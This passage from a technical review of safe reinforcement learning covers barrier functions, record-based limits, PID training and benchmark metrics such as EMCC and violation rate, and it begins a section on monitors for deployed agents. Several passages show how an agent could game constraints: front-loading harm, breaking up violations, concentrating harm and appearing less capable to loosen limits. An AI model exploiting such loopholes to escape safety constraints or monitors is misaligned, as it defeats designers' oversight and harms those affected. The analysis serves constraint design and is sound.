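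The rule can also produce harm that an unconstrained agent would have no reason to cause. Suppose the only harmful action that increases a robot's reward is a shortcut at step 10, which causes 5 units of harm. Without a constraint, the robot takes the shortcut and causes 5 units in total. Under the no-rise rule, it may take the shortcut only if it has caused at least 5 units at each of the nine earlier steps. If that earlier harm doesn't reduce its reward, the best policy causes 50 units in total, 45 of them only to keep the shortcut available.

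The assumption that the agent can choose its starting level matters most. If every episode starts with the robot standing harmlessly at its dock, the first cost is 0 and the rule forbids all harm from then on. The same rule can thus forbid all harm or none, depending on the first cost. Capping the first cost makes the results more predictable. If it can't exceed 2 and costs may not rise, no later cost can exceed 2. But an agent that benefits from harm will still start at 2 and stay there.

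### Tying the change to the remaining margin

Control theory, the engineering field concerned with steering physical systems, has a trend rule that takes the level into account. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to an obstacle. It is zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025), which applies the rule to robot navigation, gives it in this form:

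$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The margin may lose at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its current value in one step. A function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if some available action always satisfies this condition.

With a margin of 10 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the margin may fall to 8 after one step, 6.4 after two and 3.28 after five. After ten steps it is at least

$$10 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 1.07.$$

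The margin can keep shrinking, but it never reaches zero. A fall of 2 is acceptable when the margin is 10 but not when it is 5. Under the no-rise rule, by contrast, the permitted change is the same however bad the situation already is.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in a safe region exactly when its margin isn't falling at the boundary. This condition gives little guidance on how the system should behave before it reaches the boundary. Several later methods required instead that the margin never fall. This is safe but much too strict, since a robot 10 m from a wall could never move closer. The modern rule lets the margin fall, but limits the rate in proportion to the margin or to some other increasing function of it. Ames and colleagues report that, under mild mathematical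 conditions, this is the weakest requirement that guarantees safety.

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the rule barely allows the margin to fall, as in the older methods. With $\alpha = 1$, it requires only that the next margin not be negative, which is an ordinary pointwise constraint. Wachi and colleagues therefore relate barrier functions to almost-sure limits on every step.

Control engineers also use *decrease conditions*, which require a quantity to keep falling until the system reaches a target. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) writes the usual version as

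$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le -\alpha_V\big(\lVert x_t - x_d\rVert\big),$$

where $V$ is a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the system is from its target state $x_d$, and $\alpha_V$ gives the minimum fall at each distance. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, $V$ might combine the tilt of the pole with the speed at which it is falling. Such a condition is suitable for stabilising the pole, but Ames and colleagues consider it overly restrictive as a safety rule. Once $V$ has fallen to some value, it can never rise above that value again. If $V$ were a delivery robot's distance from its destination, the robot could never back out of a dead end.

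Both kinds of condition compare one state with the next, so a learning algorithm can check them directly on recorded steps, as the review points out. Run-time filters can also enforce the barrier rule.

### Barrier rules on costs and budgets

The margin doesn't have to be a physical distance. If the designer wants to keep every cost at or below 2, the margin can be $h = 2 - c_t$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the rule becomes

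$$c_{t+1} \le 0.4 + 0.8\,c_t,$$

together with a first cost of at most 2. Of the six example policies, only Steady passes, just as it did under a plain cap of 2. The barrier rule also blocks sudden jumps. After a harmless step the next cost can be at most 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.98, so the robot can approach the cap only gradually. Like the plain cap, the rule sets no limit on the total.

The remaining budget can also serve as a margin. With a budget of 10 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the robot may use at most a fifth of what is left at each step, which allows 2 units, then 1.6, then 1.28, and so on. After ten steps at the maximum, it has used 8.93 units and has 1.07 left. All six policies fail this test, including Steady, which has only 4 units left by step 7 and may use no more than 0.8 of them. The allowance is largest at the first step, so a policy can still gain by doing harm early, but the total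 can never exceed 10.

### What the guarantee depends on

A barrier rule guarantees safety only if the system starts in the safe region, a condition that *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) states explicitly. From a margin of −10, the inequality requires a margin of at least −8 at the next step and at least −1.07 after ten steps. Ames and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because a system pushed outside the safe region by noise or a modelling error will return towards it. But if the designer enforces the inequality and not the starting condition, an agent can again front-load harm by starting deep in violation and recovering as slowly as the rule allows.

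The margin must also be correct. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers systems that calculate the margin through an inexact model. If the model adds an error of at most $e$ per step, the rule can guarantee only that

$$h(x_t) \ge -\frac{e}{\alpha}.$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the margin could eventually fall to −0.5. Starting from 10, it could drop below zero after 14 steps. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the decline but lowers the final bound, because the rule then corrects each error more slowly. *CBF-RL* (2025), which uses barrier functions while training robots, derives an error term of the same form for controllers that act in discrete time steps. If the designer knows the largest possible error, adding the shortfall (0.5 in this example) to the required margin restores the guarantee.

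Learned margins make such errors hard to bound. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* defines the margin of an action as the remaining budget minus a learned forecast of future cost. It proves that the margin at the next step can fall below the chosen action's margin by at most the sum of two errors, one from the cost forecast and one from the predicted next state. This bound doesn't certify a whole run, partly because the default version of the shield still allows actions with a negative margin and only makes them less likely. Errors can also make a shield too cautious. On the simulated running robot for which the predictions were least accurate, the shield reduced average cost by 81% but also reward by 39%.

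Finally, the agent's actions must be able to affect the margin in time. Suppose again that the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall. If the margin is the distance to the wall, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, the rule allows the car to cover 6 m in the next step. At its current speed it will cover only 2 m, so it doesn't have to brake. At 8 m from the wall the rule allows only 1.6 m, which requires a speed of about 16 m/s, but the brakes can reduce the speed by only 0.5 m/s per step, so no action available to the car satisfies the rule.

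A better margin is the distance that would remain after a full stop, as in the rules for recoverable states. The car needs 40 m to stop, so its margin is −10 m when it is 30 m from the wall and 10 m when it is 50 m away. At 50 m it can hold its speed for one more step, which uses 2 m of margin. In the next step the margin may fall by only 1.6 m, so the car has to brake at about 1 m/s², and harder as the margin shrinks.

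For an aircraft, no simple formula gives the right margin. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, from the current state, much as Yun and colleagues do with their backup policy. The overall margin is either the smallest safety margin along the simulated path or the margin for reaching a known safe condition by its end, whichever is smaller. As the overall margin shrinks, the system blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, and hands over completely to the backup only if necessary.

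A safety filter using the barrier method was tested on a modified F-16 fighter jet in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the jet within all its limits on acceleration, altitude and permitted airspace, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This shows that the method can work on a fast aircraft with limited controls. Because a human pilot gave the commands, the tests don't cover a learned policy that has adapted to the filter.

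### Limits set from the agent's own record

A record-based rule compares whole periods. It might require the robot's harm this month to be at most 90% of last month's:

$$C_{k+1} \le 0.9\,C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the total cost in month $k$. A designer who doesn't know how safely the robot could operate may find this attractive, because the rule needs no judgement about the right level and still demands steady improvement.

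Economists have studied the same arrangement in factories. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory that produces more this year earns a larger bonus but faces a higher target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back, which is known as the *ratchet effect*. With harm, the incentive is reversed. If the robot causes little harm in the first month, it faces a strict limit in the second, so it has a reason to cause more harm at the start.

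Suppose a constraint requires a robot's harm to fall by at least 10% each month. A careful robot causes 20 units of harm in January and a reckless one causes 100. If both then cause as much harm as the constraint allows, the careful robot causes 144 units over the year and the reckless one 718. By December the reckless robot's monthly harm has fallen by 69%, but it still causes 31 units that month, more than the careful robot caused in January.

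Each extra unit of harm in January allows about 6.2 more units over the rest of the year. A robot that profits from harm may therefore accept a loss in January to get a looser limit later, but only if it optimises over several months. If training rewards each month separately and the robot ignores later limits, the rule still permits high harm in January but gives the robot no reason to cause it.

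Weitzman analysed a planner who announces in advance how performance will change the targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) argues that planners usually make no such commitment. In its model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner doesn't. If a firm reveals high productivity in the first period, it faces a less generous scheme in the second, so it may produce less to look unproductive. To persuade the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a larger first-period bonus than would otherwise be best. A developer who sets an agent's limits from its record has a similar problem, because a capable agent gains by appearing unable to operate more safely.

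The evidence on people is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect in experiments, but competition in the labour market almost eliminated it. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) examined nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good performance, but managers who had performed well found their next targets easier, so the paper rejected the ratchet hypothesis for this group. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

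Targets based on past performance therefore don't always discourage good performance, but the surveys concern managers whose employers can use judgement when adjusting targets. A fixed formula such as the 90% rule doesn't allow this. Designers can remove the incentive by taking the baseline from something the agent can't influence, such as the record of a separate reference policy, and by fixing the schedule of later limits in advance.

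### Training that reacts to rising cost

Some training methods use the trend of cost to enforce an ordinary budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the late corrections and swings of the standard adjustable fine to its being *integral control*, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. They added the two other parts of a PID controller, a common device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The fine becomes

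$$\lambda = \max\big(K_P\,(J-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\max(J-J_{\text{prev}},\,0),\ 0\big),$$

where $J$ is the current policy's expected cost, $J_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous policy's, $d$ is the limit and $I$ is the running sum of $J-d$, which can't go below zero. The three weights $K$ determine how strongly the fine responds to the present violation, to accumulated violations and to a rise in cost.

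Suppose the limit is 25 and the expected cost rises from 10 to 20 between two updates. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are both 0.1 and $I$ is zero, the penalty is $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, although the policy is still within the limit. The standard method would apply no penalty yet. If the cost then stays at 20, the derivative term disappears and the penalty returns to zero. The derivative term never lowers the penalty when the cost falls, so it doesn't counteract improvement.

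Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in Safety Gym. The proportional term damped most of the swings in cost while keeping rewards high. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the derivative term slowed the cost's approach to its limit and prevented it from overshooting. The method responds to the trend in cost from one policy to the next during training and doesn't restrict how harm changes within an episode.

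Later results are less consistent. When testing *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID training and the ordinary adjustable fine, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but 1% of episodes exceeded a cost of 83 with PID and 64 without it. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) extends the approach beyond reinforcement learning, to tasks such as training classifiers under fairness constraints. Belouadah and colleagues instead scale each correction by how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy.

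Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID training is sensitive to its weights and that good settings rarely carry over between tasks. Their controller adds a running estimate of whatever else is pushing the cost up or down. They combined each method with four learning algorithms in two simulated driving tasks. PID training exceeded the limit less often than training with the ordinary fine in seven of the eight comparisons, and their method exceeded it least often in all eight. The remaining violation rates were high, from 29% to 71% of training.

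Their method also uses a target based on the agent's own record, which starts at the current cost and tightens gradually toward the final limit. If the cost stays at 100, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the target is about 80 after ten updates and 28 after fifty. This permits a lot of early harm, but removing the moving target from one version of the method raised its violation rate from 33% to 65%, because imposing the final limit immediately made training unstable. The ratchet problem doesn't arise here as long as the learning algorithm doesn't set its initial cost to influence later targets. Such a schedule is reasonable for training in a simulator.

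### Trends as early warning

A trend rule is more useful as a warning than as a limit. Late exceeds a cap of 4 per step only at step 10, when its cost reaches 5. Its cost first rises at step 7, so a supervisor who watches the trend has three steps to intervene. Stooke and colleagues make a similar point about training, where a slower rise in cost towards the limit gives people monitoring the system more time to act. Alarm rules for deployed systems can use trends in the same way.

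False alarms are less of a problem in this role, because a warning can trigger a closer look without stopping the agent. Missed harm is harder to deal with. In Lottery's bad episodes, the cost is 10 from the first step and never rises, so there is no warning.

Dividing the remaining margin by the rate at which it is falling gives a rough estimate of how long it will last. If it keeps falling by 2 per step, a margin of 100 will last another 50 steps, while a margin of 4 will last only two.

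## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure

For an agent trained over millions of steps, researchers usually report the average reward and average cost per episode. Agents with the same averages can behave very differently. Since 2024, several studies have added measures that show some of these differences.

### Tasks, costs and the limit of 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning. In each task, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is Point (which moves on a flat surface), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (which has four legs). It also has to avoid some combination of hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. The layout changes at random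 for each episode, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

In the standard tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. This scale doesn't measure severity, so Spike's collision with a person has a cost of 1, while Steady's ten wall scrapes have a total cost of 10.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average reward per episode, the average undiscounted cost per episode and the *cost rate* $\rho$, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last $T$ steps on average, the average cost per training episode is within the limit $d$ when $\rho T \le d$. Ray and colleagues include all costs in the rate, not just those above the limit, because they hold that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. They acknowledge that a run with wild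 swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a long run can dilute harm from early in training.

In their results, averaged over 18 tasks, constrained policy optimization (CPO) earned 78% of an unconstrained agent's reward, and its excess over the limit was 59% of that agent's. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to an algorithm that keeps each policy update small, earned 33% of the unconstrained agent's reward, with 2% of its excess.

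*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, multi-agent tasks, and running tasks with a speed limit, and introduced a library of 16 algorithms. Safety Gym let users choose the limit on unsafe steps, but the comparisons in *Safety-Gymnasium* set it at 25 per episode, and later benchmarks have often kept this number. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, an episode of the goal-reaching task lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe on average.

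An average of 25 unsafe steps per episode could mean that every episode has 25 separate brief contacts or one unbroken 25-step violation. It could also mean 39 harmless episodes followed by one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe.

The published tables give the average cost divided by 25 and the average reward relative to an unconstrained agent. In the speed-limit task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the unconstrained agent has a normalized cost of 38.33, or about 958 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian, another method with an adjustable penalty, has a normalized cost of 0.22 and keeps 54% of the reward. Ji and colleagues also sorted the costs recorded during training into bands from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe". PPO-Lagrangian's costs were in the two extreme bands more often than CPO's, and adding a PID controller reduced the time they spent in the strongly unsafe band. The bands show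 how cost varies from one policy to the next, but not how harm is distributed within an episode.

### Eight unsafe steps in a row

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths near a circular zone in which every step costs 1. The paths have similar total costs, but the first goes deep into the zone, with a longest unbroken run of 8 unsafe steps, while the second stays closer to the edge, with a longest run of 3. The paper treats the first path as worse because a long violation is more harmful than a few occasional ones, and because steps near the edge teach the agent more about where the boundary lies.

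They therefore propose a score called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC:

1. Choose a part of training, for example the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. In a 50-step episode, a run of 8 gives 0.16 and a run of 3 gives 0.06.
3. Group the episodes into rollouts, the batches in which the agent collects experience, and keep the highest value in each rollout.
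4. Keep the 10% of rollouts with the highest values.
5. Average these values.

In symbols, if $m_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$, $l_\tau$ is the episode's length and $D$ is a rollout, the score is

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big],$$

where the average covers only the worst 10% of rollouts, as in CVaR.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms in Circle2D, a small environment they built. The agent starts to the right of a circular zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the zone's centre. The best permitted spot is in a corridor that cuts into the zone from the left, so a safe agent has to go around the zone to reach it. At level 1, the agent can also walk straight through the zone at a cost of 1 per step. Episodes last 50 steps, the cost limit is 5, and the results are averages over three training runs.

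| | SAC-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost after training | 3.32 | 9.39 |
| Cost rate during training | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| EMCC, second third | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.43 | 0.22 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which combines the adjustable fine with an algorithm that reuses stored experience, looks safer than TRPO-Lagrangian on both standard measures. It ends within the limit and has a slightly lower cost rate. But in the worst tenth of its rollouts, the longest violation lasted about 31 of the 50 steps during the first two thirds of training. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this figure fell from 23 steps to 11.

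The comparison even favours SAC-Lagrangian. Its rollouts contain one episode each, while TRPO-Lagrangian's contain ten, so the third step of the calculation picks the worst of ten episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian only. If the two behaved identically, TRPO-Lagrangian would therefore get the higher score.

TRPO-Lagrangian scored low because it had stopped exploring and walked straight through the zone towards the centre, not because it had learned to be safe. At levels 2 and 3, where the zone has further gaps in which the agent can stop, its final average cost is 9.00 and its late EMCC is 0.18 or 0.19, which corresponds to crossing the zone in about nine steps. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the average cost.

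CPO and WCSAC, the method that forecasts the distribution of future cost, had the same cost rate at level 3, averaging 0.11 unsafe steps per training step. WCSAC had longer violations during training. Its EMCC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57, while CPO's fell from 0.47 to 0.31 and then 0.20. However, WCSAC's final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO.

Dividing by episode length also exposes cases where costs look low because episodes end early. In a hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost early in training than SAC-LB, an algorithm that replaces the adjustable penalty with a barrier function. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter, which left less time for violations. Its EMCC was 0.85 in the first third of training, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

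Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. The long one is probably worse for a motor that overheats, since pauses between short violations let the motor cool. For a robot among vases, the short ones may be worse, because eight separate unsafe steps may break eight vases, while eight in a row may be a single contact with one vase.

The EMCC score also has a loophole. An agent that repeats seven unsafe steps and one safe step throughout a 50-step episode is unsafe for 44 steps, but it scores only 0.14 because its longest unsafe run is 7 steps. An agent with one run of 8 unsafe steps and no other violations scores worse, at 0.16. This matters little while researchers use EMCC only for evaluation, but Eckel and colleagues suggest building a training objective on it, and an agent could then lower its score by briefly interrupting each violation.

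### How often and by how much

A limit on the average cost doesn't distinguish many small overruns from a few large ones. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two separately. They study agents that adapt to a new task using the record of their recent attempts, without changing the underlying network. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot must run under a speed limit that it can discover only by incurring costs. Each test lasts ten episodes and has its own randomly chosen budget, so agents can exceed small budgets even when the average cost is low.

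The *violation rate* is the share of episodes that exceed the budget $B$. The *excess cost* is the average overrun, counting episodes within the budget as zero. If $G$ is the cost of an episode, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G-B,\,0)\big] = \mathbb{P}[G>B] \times \mathbb{E}\big[G-B \mid G>B\big].$$

Three methods gave these results:

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Average overrun when over budget | Excess cost |
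|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | A-Lag | 0.184 | about 12 | 2.2 |
| | Safe AD | 0.356 | about 6 | 2.2 |
| | CDT | 0.364 | about 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 0.158 | about 13 | 2.0 |
| | Safe AD | 0.123 | about 20 | 2.5 |
| | CDT | 0.239 | about 85 | 20.2 |

Safe AD learns to imitate the recorded histories of a teacher that searches for the hidden task and then exploits it. A-Lag adds a penalty on the predicted cost of each action and adjusts the penalty after every episode. In Ant, A-Lag exceeds its budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so their excess costs are equal. CDT is an earlier method that chooses actions according to the remaining budget and a target reward. It exceeds its budget almost exactly as often as Safe AD, but its overruns are about eighteen times as large. A chance constraint, which limits only the violation rate, would hardly distinguish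 CDT from Safe AD.

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag has a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeds its budget more often. Again, one method does better on violation rate and the other on excess cost, which is why Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both.

The fine can make violations less frequent but larger. With the fine fixed at zero, A-Lag in Ant had a violation rate of 0.210 and an excess cost of 1.56. Letting the fine adjust lowered the rate to 0.184 but raised the excess cost to 2.23, so the average overrun per violation grew from about 7 to 12. The fine applies only to the predicted cost of the next step, so it can't account for costs that an action causes later.

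### Overspending during training

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, with a peak simulation speed 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium in three tasks. They call a finished policy safe if its average undiscounted cost over 128 episodes is below 25. They also measure how far a method exceeded the limit on the way there:

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt,$$

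where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost of the policy after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Suppose the average cost is 75 for the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards. The excess is 50, or twice the limit, for a quarter of the time, so the cumulative violation is 0.5. As in the strong measure of violation, the later surplus of 5 doesn't reduce this figure.

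On a task in which a humanoid robot runs under a speed limit, every constrained method in this comparison ended within the limit, but all except one exceeded it during training. P3O, an algorithm that gradually raises its penalty for violations, had the largest violations, with a cost that exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over the whole of training. It also learned fastest by the benchmark's measure of reward, so a ranking based on speed and final safety would favour P3O despite these violations. Training with a PID controller led to smaller violations than training with the ordinary adjustable penalty on every task where either method exceeded the limit, although the two ended with similar results.

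Cumulative violation, like the strong measure, uses each policy's average cost. It also measures how the policy behaves when tested, whereas Ray and colleagues wanted any such measure to include everything the agent did while exploring.

On the easiest versions of two of the eight tasks, even an agent trained without any constraint stayed within the limit of 25, so a "safe" result there doesn't show how the constraint works. Tomilin and colleagues also found that for PPO-Lagrangian, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the score by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

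To test repeatability, they trained each method 20 times on each of eight tasks and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer runs. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean, and with five runs about 22%. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, which made the result look more certain than it did after 20. The Circle2D and in-context results each come from three runs per method, so their smaller differences may not be reliable, but the gap between overruns of 6 and 111 is much less likely to be due to chance.

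### A survival rule in place of a budget

Some harms don't add up like spending from a budget. Too much force on a simulated walker's joint indicates a bad gait at that moment, and gentle steps elsewhere don't make up for it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the budget with a probability of survival. A step with cost $c$ has a survival probability of $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strictness. The agent gets credit for later rewards only in proportion to its chance of having survived so far. This survival is only part of the calculation, so the simulated robot itself can carry on.

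If $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent keeps 90% of its future credit after one unit of harm and 37% after ten. After a hundred units it keeps almost nothing, so further harm has hardly any effect on its score. This favours concentrating harm. Suppose one policy has accumulated 10 units at the moment of measurement in every episode, while another has accumulated 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both average 10, but their survival probabilities are

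$$e^{-1} \approx 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-10} \approx 0.90.$$

The second policy looks much safer under the survival rule, although its disasters are worse. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that the survival probability can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit.

A *violation-depth profile* shows when the two rules should agree. For each amount of harm $b$, it gives the discounted time the agent spends with at least $b$ already accumulated. The rules agree if this curve starts at its highest possible value and falls exponentially. The survival probability is then $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the average accumulated harm. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a limit of 25 on the total is equivalent to requiring a survival probability of at least $1/3.5$, or about 29%.

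For their tests on Safety-Gymnasium, Milosevic and colleagues converted the limit of 25 into a per-step threshold of $25 \times (1-\gamma)$. This is 0.25 if $\gamma = 0.99$, whereas an undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps averages 0.025 per step. The profiles came closest to the required shape in two of the speed-limit tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. The mismatch was clearest in a task where a car presses buttons. Its curve fell almost exponentially but started at the wrong height. With $\lambda$ fixed, one of their algorithms either exceeded the limit on this task or lost most of its reward.

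On the goal-reaching task with the Point robot, neither algorithm met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3. So if there is a mismatch in the profile, the survival rule can't be relied on to enforce a budget, but training can still succeed.

### A limit of zero

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, object to the limit of 25. They argue that if a cost represents a catastrophe, even one is too many, and a positive limit is another setting to tune. They set the limit to zero for twelve algorithms, including their own, and trained each five times on eight tasks. They also report the share of episodes without a violation, and a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero.

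Five of the algorithms gave these results on the harder version of Point's goal-reaching task:

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| Projection-based CPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| PID training | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

The first four methods have almost the same average cost and would all pass the usual limit of 25. Projection-based CPO has fewer episodes with violations than SB-TRPO, but those episodes average about 95 unsafe steps, compared with 56 for SB-TRPO. Projection-based CPO's negative reward means that on balance it moved away from the goals, so part of its safety comes from not doing the task.

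In a task where a car drives in circles, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22 and no violations in 86% of episodes. The other 14% must have averaged about 157 unsafe steps. This pattern resembles Lottery, but the standard deviation of 37 suggests that a few bad training runs may account for much of it. The table doesn't show whether any single policy produced both kinds of episode.

CPO tends to become overcautious when the cost limit is zero. Whenever its cost is too high, it devotes the whole update to reducing cost, which often leads to a policy that achieves little. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest available cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. It avoided violations in 98% to 100% of episodes in three tasks but in only 47% to 79% in the other five, so setting the limit to zero doesn't ensure that the policy avoids violations.

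A limit of zero also doesn't suit every application. Tomilin and colleagues point out that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety impossible for a self-driving car, whereas controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error.

The two additional measures in *SB-TRPO* do not reflect how bad a violation is. An episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with 1,000. FOCOPS has a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO in the goal-reaching task (2.2 compared with 1.6), even though two thirds of its episodes contain a violation, because the rewards in the remaining third are so high.

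### Early and late harm get the same score

None of these benchmarks measures when harm occurs within an episode. EMCC distinguishes the first third of training from the last, and cumulative violation covers all of training, but neither depends on whether a violation comes at step 10 or step 990 of an episode. The table applies the new measures to the six example policies, with a cost of 1 for each harmful step, a budget of 5, and one-episode rollouts for EMCC.

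| Policy | Average cost | EMCC | Violation rate | Excess cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 1.0 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| Spike | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Early | 4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Late | 4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Credit | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Lottery | 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.5 | 90% |

Early and Late match in every column because reversing the order of steps doesn't change how many are unsafe or how long the longest unsafe run is. The new measures separate Lottery from Spike and Credit, which have the same average. But the 0/1 costs make Spike and Credit look like the safest policies after Lottery's harmless episodes, even though each includes a collision with a person.

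The violation-depth profile depends on timing. Early has accumulated four unsafe steps by step 4 and stays at four for seven steps, while Late reaches four only at the last step. However, Milosevic and colleagues use the profile to predict when two rules agree, not to rank agents. If used as a score, it would rank Late above Early, because Late spends less time with the harm already done.

Timing would be easy to measure, because Safety Gym and its successors return a cost at every step. Plotting the average cost at each step of the episode would distinguish Early from Late. With 0/1 costs, it would also distinguish Steady, which averages 1 at every step, from Lottery, which averages 0.1. With the original costs, both average 1 at every step, so only a plot of individual episodes would show the difference.

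### Whether agents exploit the gaps

These experiments show that agents with the same reported averages can differ in how concentrated their costs are. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate but very different runs of violations, and in Ant the same excess cost came from overruns of 6 and of 12. Mathematically, the averages also can't distinguish early harm from late harm within an episode, but none of the studies measured whether trained agents differ in timing.

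Whether agents look for behaviour that a constraint doesn't count is a separate question. Where the studies describe an agent's behaviour, the reward is enough to explain it. TRPO-Lagrangian crossed the forbidden zone in Circle2D because the reward was higher near the centre, and its short violations were a by-product of taking the shortest path. In a goal-reaching task in CRAX, an unconstrained agent cut through hazards and reached 33 goals in one episode, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31.

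Agents don't always use their whole budget. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget in two CRAX tasks, while SAC-Lagrangian had average costs of 5.4 and 0.4 in the same tasks and earned less reward. An ideal optimiser would have used the remaining budget if doing so increased its reward, so these agents' behaviour also reflects how their algorithms learn.

A direct test would train the same algorithm on the same reward under two different constraints, such as a limit on total harm and a limit on the longest violation, and compare when harm occurs. If changing the constraint moved harm into the steps or episodes that the new constraint ignores, the constraint would be the likely cause. The test would also need a task in which the agent can earn the same reward by doing harm early, late, all at once or a little at a time. Otherwise, the agent might favor one pattern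 because it earns more reward.

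## Alarm rules for deployed systems

A monitor tracks a deployed agent's costs to determine when someone should step in. Like a constraint, it has to combine harm over time, and it can react to single steps, to a total or to recent changes. A constraint shapes the policy during training, whereas a monitor raises an alarm and leaves the response to a person or another program. It can therefore miss harm, raise the alarm too late or raise it when nothing is wrong. A more sensitive monitor raises true alarms sooner but also raises more false ones.

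### Three rules from quality control

Factories have faced this problem for about a century, and statisticians have developed three standard rules for it. Each compares new readings with a baseline from normal operation. Let $x_t$ be the reading at step $t$, measured in standard deviations from the baseline mean.

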